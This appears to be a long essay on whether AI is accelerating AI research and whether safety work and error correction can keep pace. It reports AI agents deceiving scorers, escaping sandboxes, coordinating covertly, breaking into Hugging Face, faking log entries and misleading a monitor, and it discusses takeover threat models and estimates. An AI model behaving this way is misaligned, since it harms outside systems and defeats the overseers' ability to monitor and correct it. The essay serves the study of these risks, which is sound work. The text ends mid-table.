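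Before this assessment, Todd had thought it too early to say whether there was an acceleration, because Mythos was one data point and might be explained by an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic could not sustain. METR had access to the computing data and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, which answers part of Todd's doubt. But the estimated size of the acceleration still depends on the method. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across different ways of analysing the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models.

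Readers can't check much of this because of Anthropic's redactions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that describing what drives the speedup would risk giving other developers a roadmap. He agreed that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, and said it is hard to tell exactly how much.

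Doubling the rate of AI progress may require researchers' labour to speed up by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that capabilities grow through better algorithms and more computing power, so for algorithms alone to double the overall rate, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and chips for experiments. If the two are equally important and the supply of chips is unchanged, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or about four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she guesses that labour has to become about ten times faster.

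Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Her guess is close to the twelvefold speedup that Anthropic's staff informally report, but METR warns that such reports are hard to interpret. The calculation is also sensitive to its starting figure. If the overall acceleration is 1.4 instead of 2, the same reasoning gives labour that is only about three times as fast, before allowing for easy ideas running out.

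Anthropic changed its public position within days on whether it had met its safety policy's threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress. Cotra explains that the company meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Mowshowitz reported that in early November, Anthropic's amended filing for its stock-market listing stated that it "may imminently meet" this definition. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes another amendment, filed on 10 November, in which Anthropic said it had determined that it met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models". A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, but called that assessment uncertain.

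The determination is therefore partly a forecast, which a company needs if it wants a warning before the event. The warning may still come late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not always recognised an acceleration immediately and might not recognise a future one in time.

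Better measurement may not solve this soon. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. Forecasters had also been too cautious. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

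### What might hold the loop back

Cotra's figures can also support a more sceptical conclusion. If researchers work ten times as fast but progress only doubles, something other than their labour is limiting progress.

Chips for experiments are the most likely bottleneck. If labour and experiments are equally important, as her calculation assumes, doubling *S* multiplies the rate of research by only the square root of 2, and each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1/2) times as long as the last. The loop would accelerate only if *r* were above 2. At the central estimate of 1.2, it would slow down, with each doubling taking 26 per cent longer than the one before.

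Forethought replies that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If the number of useful experiments that fit on the same chips doubled each time *S* doubled, the extra requirement would disappear and the original model would apply again. Much therefore depends on whether small experiments can replace large ones. They sometimes can, as when Yang and colleagues tuned a small network and transferred the settings to a large one. But some effects appear only in large models, and studying those takes a lot of compute.

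Other obstacles may become important once AI has sped up everything else. If people have to do a tenth of a project themselves at their old speed, the whole project can never go more than ten times faster, however good the AI is at the rest. That tenth might be choosing which problem to work on. METR's evidence is weakest on this kind of work, because its benchmarks mostly consist of tasks with clear answers. According to McCandlish's summary of METR's conclusions, AI cannot yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training a model.

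METR looked for bottlenecks at Anthropic in algorithms, data, training compute and experiment compute. It saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. But METR has little confidence in its current view of the bottlenecks, because that view changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the analysis.

More chips may relieve the shortage over a longer period. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in each sector helps the others and higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. The result holds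 despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. The simulation is an illustration, and Ord's objection applies if the model leaves out generation time. But even if chips hold back the software loop, that may give people only a few more years to learn.

Expert opinion has moved towards shorter times since METR's assessment. In 2018 Christiano was the best-known advocate of a slow takeoff. He expected the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano thought in November 2026 that AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below half. He thinks some people are overreacting, since small changes in an exponential trend can move the forecast date a long way. That sensitivity also makes the new dates poor grounds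 for confidence about when the transition will happen, including confidence that it is further off.

### From faster AI to faster safety research

Researchers may get more safety research done in a month than they used to, because AI can do some of the work. Programmers can use it to write tests and repeat other groups' experiments. It can search thousands of agents' logs for signs of cheating, and it might take over jobs that people have done by hand, such as grouping the features in one of Ameisen and colleagues' graphs.

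A safety project that once took a year might have involved six months of programming and analysis, three months of people judging whether the results meant what they seemed to mean, and three months of waiting for training runs and long experiments. If AI makes only the programming and analysis ten times faster, the project takes 6.6 months instead of 12. But if capabilities are advancing at twice their old rate, they advance in those 6.6 months as much as they once did in about 13, which is slightly more than they used to advance during the original year-long project.

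If AI could also do the judging ten times faster, the project would take 3.9 months and safety research would start to catch up. The people in charge would then have to trust the AI's judgement about whether AI is safe. Whether they could trust it depends on how well AI does research and how far anyone can check its work.

Extra AI labour may speed up safety research more than capabilities research, because much safety research needs fewer chips. In a model of the kind Cotra uses, ten times as much labour makes a project 3.2 times faster if labour counts for half of the inputs, and 6.3 times faster if it counts for four fifths. Safety research would gain this advantage only if companies gave AI systems enough computing time to work on it, even though they could use the same chips to improve the next model.

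Some experiments cannot go much faster, including METR's timing of skilled people on long tasks. Researchers face a similar limit when testing whether a model's aims drift over months of continuous work. They can run a thousand copies for a day each to find rare failures, but each copy will have only one day of experience. Simulating a long deployment at higher speed might work, but only if the model does not recognise the simulation.

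Outside review is slow too. METR published its review of Anthropic's models as of 15 July on 5 November, almost four months later. If progress were twice as fast as before, the company would have made advances in that time that used to take more than seven months. The review still gave outsiders useful evidence about how well Anthropic recognises its own thresholds, but it came too late to influence how the company first used those models. Laws and agreements between companies usually take even longer, and the people who negotiate them cannot have an AI consent on their behalf.

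According to UA.News, Anthropic warned in its stock-market filing that AI could speed up model development faster than the company can develop, test and apply suitable safety measures. Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it assumes the crucial events will come after 2027, but also if it would fail in that case. No amount of AI labour can make up for starting an experiment late if the experiment needs two years.

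## Can errors be found and corrected along the way?

Extra months help only if people use them to look for problems and can still correct the errors they find. Yudkowsky accepts that AI developers can learn from their failures for a while, but argues that they will have no second chance with the system where an error matters most.

### The first critical try

Yudkowsky set out the argument in June 2022 in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. He did not claim that alignment is impossible. If a textbook arrived from a hundred years in the future with all the simple ideas that work, he thought, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. But people normally learn what goes into such a textbook by failing many times, and here a single failure could kill everyone. He and Nate Soares restated the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which divides the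 development of AI into the time before a system could defeat humanity and the time after. The argument has four premises:

1. At some point an AI system, or a group of them, will be able to defeat any human attempt to correct it. Yudkowsky calls the first such occasion the first critical try.
2. If the system has the wrong aims at that point, it will use this ability, and nobody will get to try again.
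3. Until then, developers can test their methods only on systems that people can still correct.
4. The two settings differ in ways that affect whether the methods work.

If all four are true, the methods have to work the first time, in conditions where nobody has tested them.

The claim that the two settings differ is the most disputed. Yudkowsky gave several reasons for it. A more intelligent system has options that a weaker one lacks, and perhaps new ways of thinking. Some faults may not appear earlier, since a system cannot face a real choice about whether to overpower its makers until it is able to. A rapid gain in ability might also break several assumptions behind a safety method at once. Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well until it is strong enough to win, is one way the argument could prove correct, but the argument does not require deceit, because even an honest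 system may not know how it would act once it had the opportunity.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot retrieve after launch. In August 1993, after three decades of sending spacecraft to other planets, NASA lost contact with its Mars Observer three days before it was due to enter orbit. The loss shows that experience and careful testing may not be enough. But NASA could send more probes afterwards, so the comparison does not support the premise that there would be no second attempt.

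The argument also holds if people gradually lose the ability to change course, as Mowshowitz expects. He thinks there would still be a point of no return, after which no human decision makes a practical difference. A gradual loss might even be worse for the people involved, because they would not know which of their attempts was the critical one.

### The case for iteration

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano gave the main reason to expect useful practice at correcting AI systems before one arrives that can't be corrected. He argued that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, somebody will probably build a slightly less capable one. Companies have strong incentives to build and sell it, so the world will already have experience with it. The last system people can correct would then be much like the first one they can't, and would probably share many of its faults.

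Christiano answered *AGI Ruin* in 2022, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed that people have to get the first critical try right, but denied that this stops them learning about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Researchers can produce small versions of a failure on purpose, try to fix them and see which fixes last. He thought the lack of a second chance made the scientific problem only somewhat harder, but the institutional problem vastly harder, because nothing forces a company to solve alignment before it goes ahead. He also agreed that there might never be a clear alarm that convinces everybody.

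Yudkowsky can reply that gradual progress in capabilities does not rule out a treacherous turn, because two systems may be very similar in ability even though only one of them would win a fight with people.

Small steps also help only if people notice what goes wrong at each one. To use invented numbers, suppose there are ten generations of AI between today's models and the first critical try, each with a 5 per cent chance that a safety method stops working. If nobody notices these failures, the chance that at least one remains uncorrected by the end is about 40 per cent. If overseers catch and fix nine in ten of them before the next generation, that chance falls to about 5 per cent. A treacherous turn would be so dangerous because it would make failures hardest to detect in the last few generations.

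Yann LeCun thinks the worry comes much too early. In 2024 he compared it to asking in 1925 how to control aircraft that carry hundreds of passengers across oceans at nearly the speed of sound. Nobody could have made such aircraft safe before the turbojet existed, and he expects AI, like aircraft, to become safer as people work out its design. He therefore denies that a system beyond correction will arrive before people have learned to build it safely. His critics answer that airliners, like boilers, fail one at a time. LeCun also believes that human-level intelligence will require a different kind of system from language models. If he is right, people have more time, but what they learn from language models may not apply to that system.

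Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the first premise in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish intelligence from power and argue that AI systems get power mainly because people give it to them. A business, they say, would not let an AI run anything important until it had proved reliable at less important work, where an AI with badly wrong aims would usually fail. They regard deception by models as a serious engineering problem that developers can address with the usual audits, monitoring, restricted access and fail-safes. This reasoning is strong when institutions hand over control slowly and on purpose, but weaker if a system can take access that nobody meant to give it, which happened in the summer of 2026.

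### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot" for the company and the world.

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit flaws in software. It ran each agent on an isolated computer without internet access and turned off some of the safeguards it uses for customers, to see the models' full ability. The agents could all reach the same internal service for installing software, and they turned it into a message board. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

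| Date | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Started leaving notes for one another during training | |
| 26 May | Reached the internet | Around this time, an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the shared service | Staff followed up an alert, traced it to an evaluation and advised that it need not stop |
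| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the known routes and resumed testing |
| 8 July | Found another route to the internet and rebuilt the message board | |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19–20 July | Took administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI followed up an alert, began stopping the tests and connected its agents to the attack |

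The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

Three outside researchers later spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

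The agents were trying to cheat on a test. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among these 198. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary published under the same title, writes that the agents had a way to produce the answer to any task within four hours. But they believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had got the answer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

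### Why nobody stopped it earlier

OpenAI's security alert on 19 July came 68 days after the first note and eight days after the break-in began. Hugging Face had discovered the intrusion first. The delay occurred despite earlier evidence. One team had seen message-board activity in late May and other staff had identified the board in June, but the leaders in charge of the July response did not know it existed, according to OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

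OpenAI's repairs in early July fixed a fault in the software but left the models inclined to look for such faults. OpenAI blocked the routes to the internet that it knew about and restarted its tests on 7 July. By the next day the agents were back on the internet by another route.

The models had acquired this inclination in training. OpenAI later searched the records of a training run that contributed to the main model, and found that cheating, probing its computer systems and serious unauthorised communication between agents had all become more common as the run went on. Training had rewarded agents that cheated successfully, which made later cheating more likely. OpenAI believes the agents learned to cooperate without permission because it had trained them to cooperate with permission on other tasks. It discovered all this only after the attack, when it knew what to look for.

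OpenAI's monitoring of the models' written reasoning might have stopped the attack, but the company did not run it on these tests. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made this claim after improving its monitoring with this incident in mind, so the system should do well on this case.

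### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI isolated its test computers more strictly and restricted their internet access. It now requires monitoring of its stronger models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in evaluations or in training by trial and error. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI is also training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from agents with no authority over them.

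Some of these measures look effective. In a new test, models were over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems when OpenAI gave them the instructions and tools it uses in its products, though the company calls these experiments preliminary. The outside researchers did not assess the safeguards or the planned changes, because their agreement with OpenAI did not cover either. METR has since called for independent investigations of root causes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026) reports that these would examine whether a developer's countermeasures reliably address what caused the misbehaviour, and could take weeks or months, which may be as long as the gap between one model and the next.

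It is also getting harder for people to examine the evidence themselves. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 very long transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

The changes did not prevent further incidents. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a restriction on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, and by 25 September it had announced a pause in all other tool-using work with its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI responded faster than it had in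 the summer and was more willing to stop, but the underlying tendency had reappeared two months after the attack.

### When a penalty teaches concealment

Christiano discussed the attack in the Hinton Lectures, public talks he gave in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026. By then he had headed safety at the US government's main AI agency and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI, but he was speaking for himself. In the first lecture he said that people are in "an escalating conflict" with the AI systems they build. Developers train models to get high scores, and the models increasingly cheat to get them. Rob Wiblin's introduction to the published lectures summarises Christiano's evidence that models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly when developers penalise cheating, and that nobody can yet count on any of the proposed fixes.

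The clearest support for this is an experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues, in which a penalty taught a model to leave its plans to cheat out of its reasoning. In the Hugging Face case, agents tried to hide their cheating just because they expected the scorer to fail anyone who had obviously cheated. They worked hard to make their cheating look legitimate, and developed a way to make the record show one command while they ran another. Greenblatt counts more than 96 transcripts with such faked entries, over 7 per cent of those he had, although all the fakes he saw were small tests that a reader would easily notice.

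The same investigation suggests that the concealment was limited, because the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They tried to fool an automated scorer, and they discussed their plans in reasoning that people could read. Some agents read the message board, called the activity unethical and refused to take part. It seems that penalties can teach a model to hide its cheating from whatever it expects to judge it, and that in July the agents did not expect people to judge them. Training models against human reports of cheating might change that.

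Wiblin says in the introduction that the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, and that the main things missing were a view of humans as obstacles and the ambition to take over fully. Christiano was more measured when he spoke to reporters in October. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"* (2026), he says such incidents have caused "very small-scale harms", but that these might become irreversible with much more powerful systems trained on a wider range of tasks.

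In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz thinks many people will doubt this last step. He lists ways a more powerful version of the incident could still end well. For example, the AI might get its reward and lose interest in further control, or people might notice the problem while they could still undo it. He still thinks the danger is real, because an AI that had seized control of its own scoring would have a reason to stop anyone from taking that control away.

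### How Christiano's estimates have moved

Press reports of the lectures often quoted a 50 per cent chance of takeover. Christiano has given several estimates, which answer different questions.

| Date | Estimate | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 22% chance of an AI takeover | All things considered, with no deadline |
| September 2026 | 4% chance of catastrophic loss of control within one year, 15% within three | All things considered |
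| November 2026, lecture | "Something like a coin flip" | If people built AI as quickly as they could and in the easiest way |
| November 2026, interview | More like 10% than 1% within one year | Significantly more than 10% if developers go full speed ahead without precautions that slow them down |
| November 2026, interview | About one in three for superintelligence within one year | If development continues on its present course without slowing |

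He defines takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and deciding what happens in the world, when a person would have as little chance of stopping them as of stopping the US military. He hopes the risk is much lower than 50%, because he does not expect people to develop AI in the fastest possible way. He still called the risk high over the next three years, and "exceptionally high" even with realistic government responses. He warned that any number is a subjective opinion.

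Christiano's estimate for the coming year may have changed less than the headlines suggest. The 4 per cent figure comes from his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026). Measured by ratios, 4 is closer to 10 than to 1, so his looser statement in November fits either a small increase or a large one. He was more explicit about the speed of progress. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), two months earlier he had thought a sustained acceleration had an even chance, and he now put the chance at about two thirds, though he had little confidence in the data. He had also changed his mind about how soon powerful AI might arrive. In the 2023 interview *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, he gave it a 15 per cent chance of arriving by 2030 and a 40 per cent chance by 2040.

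Commenters on Christiano's September statement recalled that he and Yudkowsky had for years represented opposite ends of the field, with Christiano the more hopeful. Another pointed to a 2016 essay in which Christiano was already "extremely unhappy" with a significant risk of trouble. His account of how things might go wrong has changed little since. When Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him again in November 2026, Christiano said his most obvious mistake had been to expect slower progress.

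His case for iteration depended on that slower progress. The slow takeoff he expected in 2018 would have given people years with slightly weaker systems before more capable ones arrived. In 2026 he thinks that within six months of being fully automated, AI research could make more progress on algorithms than it has in nearly a decade. Each system would still follow a slightly weaker one, but people might have the weaker one for only a few weeks. He also doubts that developers assess risk well enough to notice when things start to go wrong. These are reasons for his call to slow down. He now spends most of his time on theoretical work that could serve as a backup if current alignment methods fail.

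### Which side does 2026 support?

The attack on Hugging Face counts against the idea that serious faults stay hidden until it is too late. The fault behind it appeared in a mild form in May, when an agent left a note asking for a missing file, and OpenAI's staff saw signs of it within two weeks. If the company had followed these up, it would have had more than a month to prevent the break-in. Researchers have since learned a good deal about how the fault developed, as Christiano predicted in 2022 would happen after such failures. He was also right about where the difficulty would be, since the company had useful evidence and suitable monitoring but did not use them in time.

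However, nobody has shown that correction would have worked against a system that resisted it. OpenAI could stop the agents because it still controlled the computers they ran on. It could reconstruct what they had done because their reasoning was readable and the original records were intact, despite agents' attempts to alter them. Hugging Face could expel the intruders and replace its stolen credentials. A more capable system trying to keep its access would have reason to attack each of these advantages. So far, people have corrected errors after they did damage, in cases where the damage was small enough to survive.

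Advocates of iteration can fairly say that aviation also became safe through survivable errors. The equivalent evidence for AI would be that escapes become rarer and milder as models become more capable. A few months of incidents at one company is too little evidence to show a trend in either direction. One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get".

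OpenAI's 30-minute rule is a reasonable response to the July incident, in which the agents took several hours to organise and about three days to begin their attack. It will help in the next case if the monitor detects the behaviour, the alert reaches someone willing to stop an expensive experiment, and the agents have not learned to keep their plans out of the reasoning the monitor reads.

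## Can AI systems do the missing safety research?

If AI improves faster than people can study it, they might use AI to help. Good hoped for something like this when he wrote that an ultraintelligent machine might tell us how to keep it under control. The modern proposal starts with a weaker machine. Developers would align a system that does alignment research about as well as the best human experts, use it to work out how to align a somewhat stronger system, and repeat the process up to superintelligence.

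### From a blog post to company plans

Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, made the proposal in March 2022 on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. He called the first such system a minimal viable product for alignment, after the startup term for the simplest version of a product worth releasing. He reasoned that even if people could not solve the whole alignment problem, they might still be able to build a system that could. The system would not have to be smarter than the best experts, because it could work much faster and try many ideas at once.

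Leike told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that he was optimistic partly because evaluation is easier than generation for many tasks, including alignment research. A finished sudoku takes a minute or two to check, even if it took hours to solve. If people can recognise good ideas about alignment as easily, the AI does not have to be right very often. If they can't, Leike argued, they are in trouble anyway, because they would also fail to recognise good ideas from other people.

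OpenAI adopted the plan in July 2023, when it set up a Superalignment team under Leike and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. TIME reported that the team had given itself four years and had a fifth of OpenAI's computing power. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, describes the aim as building a trustworthy human-level alignment researcher and then using it to solve the rest of the problem. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike, who moved to Anthropic, wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get the computing power it needed. This suggests that such a plan can run short of resources in a company with other uses for its chips, though it is not evidence against the technical idea.

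The idea has lasted longer than the team, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both published plans that rely on AI to help people oversee stronger AI. Meanwhile, companies are automating AI research in general. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a 2026 Apollo Research report by Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, divides this automation into handing over the work itself, the review of the work, and the decisions. They think companies have nearly finished handing over the work, while people still make most of the important decisions.

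Review of AI agents' activity is already more automated than outsiders might expect. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from Anthropic's figures that its automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' activity a week, and that people read about 50 of these. The monitors flag only one or two transcripts in every thousand, so people read about one in a million of all transcripts, or fewer. The report also quotes leaders at these companies who acknowledge that nobody has solved alignment well enough yet.

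### What safe automation would need

*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, examines how AI systems could do this research. He argues that if humans can work out how to build an aligned superintelligence on their own, they should also be able to build an AI that does alignment research as well as top human experts, because that should be no harder. They might also be able to build the AI researcher but not an aligned superintelligence, in which case they would need the AI's help. He thinks there is "a real shot" at automating the research safely if people can evaluate it, deal with AI systems that might sabotage it, and give it enough time and resources.

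Some kinds of alignment research are harder to evaluate than others. The easiest to evaluate is work measured by a score, such as how often a model gives in to a user's mistaken opinion. Experimental work, such as Betley's study of emergent misalignment, is harder to judge, but other researchers can repeat the experiment and test what its explanation predicts. Carlsmith thinks science has a good record with such work. He is most worried about what he calls conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. His main examples from outside alignment are philosophy and long-range forecasting. Within alignment, he includes identifying new threats and writing safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe.

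He would therefore automate the experimental work first and use it to find better ways of checking the conceptual work. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data. Physicists from other fields would then try to recover those results with the model's help, perhaps by listening to two copies argue opposite sides. If they usually reached the right answer, the method would have helped them judge questions outside their expertise. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether the method helps people find them.

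Evaluators can also consider where a piece of work came from. A scientist who reads a colleague's paper usually has good reason to think the colleague was trying to get it right. Carlsmith points out that people may lack this assurance about an AI, which weakens Leike's argument that human and AI proposals are equally hard to judge. Reviewers who are good at catching honest mistakes may miss ones hidden on purpose.

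An AI that was scheming, meaning secretly working against its overseers to gain power, could sabotage its safety research or withhold good ideas. Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that the models of early 2025 were scheming, and plausible that the first AIs capable of doing this research would not be either. If those AIs were scheming, developers might be able to detect and prevent it. If not, they might still get useful work from a scheming AI by checking everything it produced, though Carlsmith says this option should scare us.

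Detection has not become easier since he wrote. According to Pistillo and colleagues, standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish production models from models deliberately trained to be misaligned, including one called "Hacker-Opus".

Resources are the easiest of his conditions to understand, and he admits he has no clever answer to a shortage of them. Alignment is a young field with few experts and few examples of excellent work to train an AI on. Even a company with a good automated researcher might not give it enough chips or wait for its results. He thinks trying to do all this work during an intelligence explosion would be extremely dangerous, so he wants developers to hold back capabilities even if the automation succeeds.

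### Ten faults with a score

The best evidence that AI can do some of this research comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme. They chose ten known faults of language models, including deception, flattery, inventing facts, and obeying harmful requests in disguise. For each fault they picked a small open model and three to five public tests. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked on it in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating these steps:

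1. An agent reads a survey of earlier research and a leaderboard of what the other agents have tried.
2. It proposes a training method and describes it in a short paper before seeing any result.
3. A monitor, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, reads the code. It rejects the method if it uses test data or copies the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
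5. A separate program scores the trained model and posts the result for all five agents to see.

The score for each test is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares (the *n*th root of the product of *n* numbers). A method that gets 60 per cent on each of three tests therefore scores 60 per cent overall, while one that gets 90 per cent on two and nothing on the third scores zero. This scoring stops an agent from winning by fixing only the easy part of a fault. Chen and colleagues also disqualified any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

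The agents made progress on all ten faults. For each fault, the leading method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The method selected for further testing still helped on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The trained models also behaved better in nearly all audits with Petri, a tool in which an AI holds long conversations with a model to try to draw out bad behaviour. However, when the agents worked on only one test for a fault, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

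Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours. The ideas covered seven of the ten faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150.

But the researchers do not treat this as a direct comparison. Each person submitted an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored attempts, so luck inflates it. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's other abilities intact, which suggests that designing a fix without feedback is hard. The experiment shows what fast trial and error can achieve when there is a score to aim at. It is weaker evidence that the agents had better ideas. In a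 separate comparison of 30 runs each, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

The agents also cheated in 39 of their 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In ten cases an agent built training data to imitate a test, and in eight it tried to mislead the monitor about a method that broke the rules. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. They say these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined one might tamper with the scoring.

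A smaller experiment comes closer to the plan of having a weaker model align a stronger one. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 try to align an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, taken before most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set had only about 2,400 examples and brought the early model's alignment score on the Petri audits to 65 per cent. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent.

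This is an impressive result for so little data. However, Sonnet chose its data using the same kind of audit that measured the result, and the audit covered only the ten faults. The researchers also did not test whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks. OpenAI's agents had learned to cheat during that kind of training before they attacked Hugging Face.

### Two questions without a score

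Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research that has no score to improve. They used the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so an agent could not look up the answers. The people who had spent months on each question could judge what the agent produced. One question, from a team that included researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works with tables of data is given data unlike its training data.

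The agents, which again ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and chips for experiments. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired nearly every technical fault without help. Most of the experts Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on such faults. But the original authors gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

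The agents began with sensible ideas, often close to those of the human researchers, but gave up on them after small, inconclusive experiments. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals that did not work and concluded that no such signal exists, which one of the original authors called "a huge leap". Both left more than half of their budget for running the model unused.

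Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented results, and the agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. So an AI researcher can be honest and hard-working and still produce unreliable research.

Two papers make a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. When the team repeated one task with a different model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they found nearly all the same weaknesses. Companies have released stronger models since then, so the result may understate what AI can do now. The result still shows that an agent can be excellent at the engineering in AI research but have much weaker judgement, and conceptual safety research depends mostly on judgement.

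The experiment also provides some evidence on Leike's claim that checking is easier than creating. An AI reviewer examined the agents' drafts over fifteen rounds and never accepted one, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. In this case, AI seems to have been better at recognising bad research than at doing good research. But both papers were bad, so the experiment doesn't show whether the reviewer would have accepted a good one. Another AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its opinion too much weight.

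### The checking problem

Even when reviewers are good, much of the work they approve may be unsound if most of the work they receive is unsound. Suppose AI systems submit 100 proposals for making the next model safe, and 20 of them are sound. Human reviewers pass 95 per cent of the sound proposals and 10 per cent of the unsound ones. They therefore pass 19 sound proposals and 8 unsound ones, so about 30 per cent of the proposals they pass are unsound.

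These numbers are invented, but they show what the result depends on. The other rows in the table each change one thing about this case.

| Case | Sound proposals passed | Unsound proposals passed | Unsound share of those passed |
|---|---|---|---|
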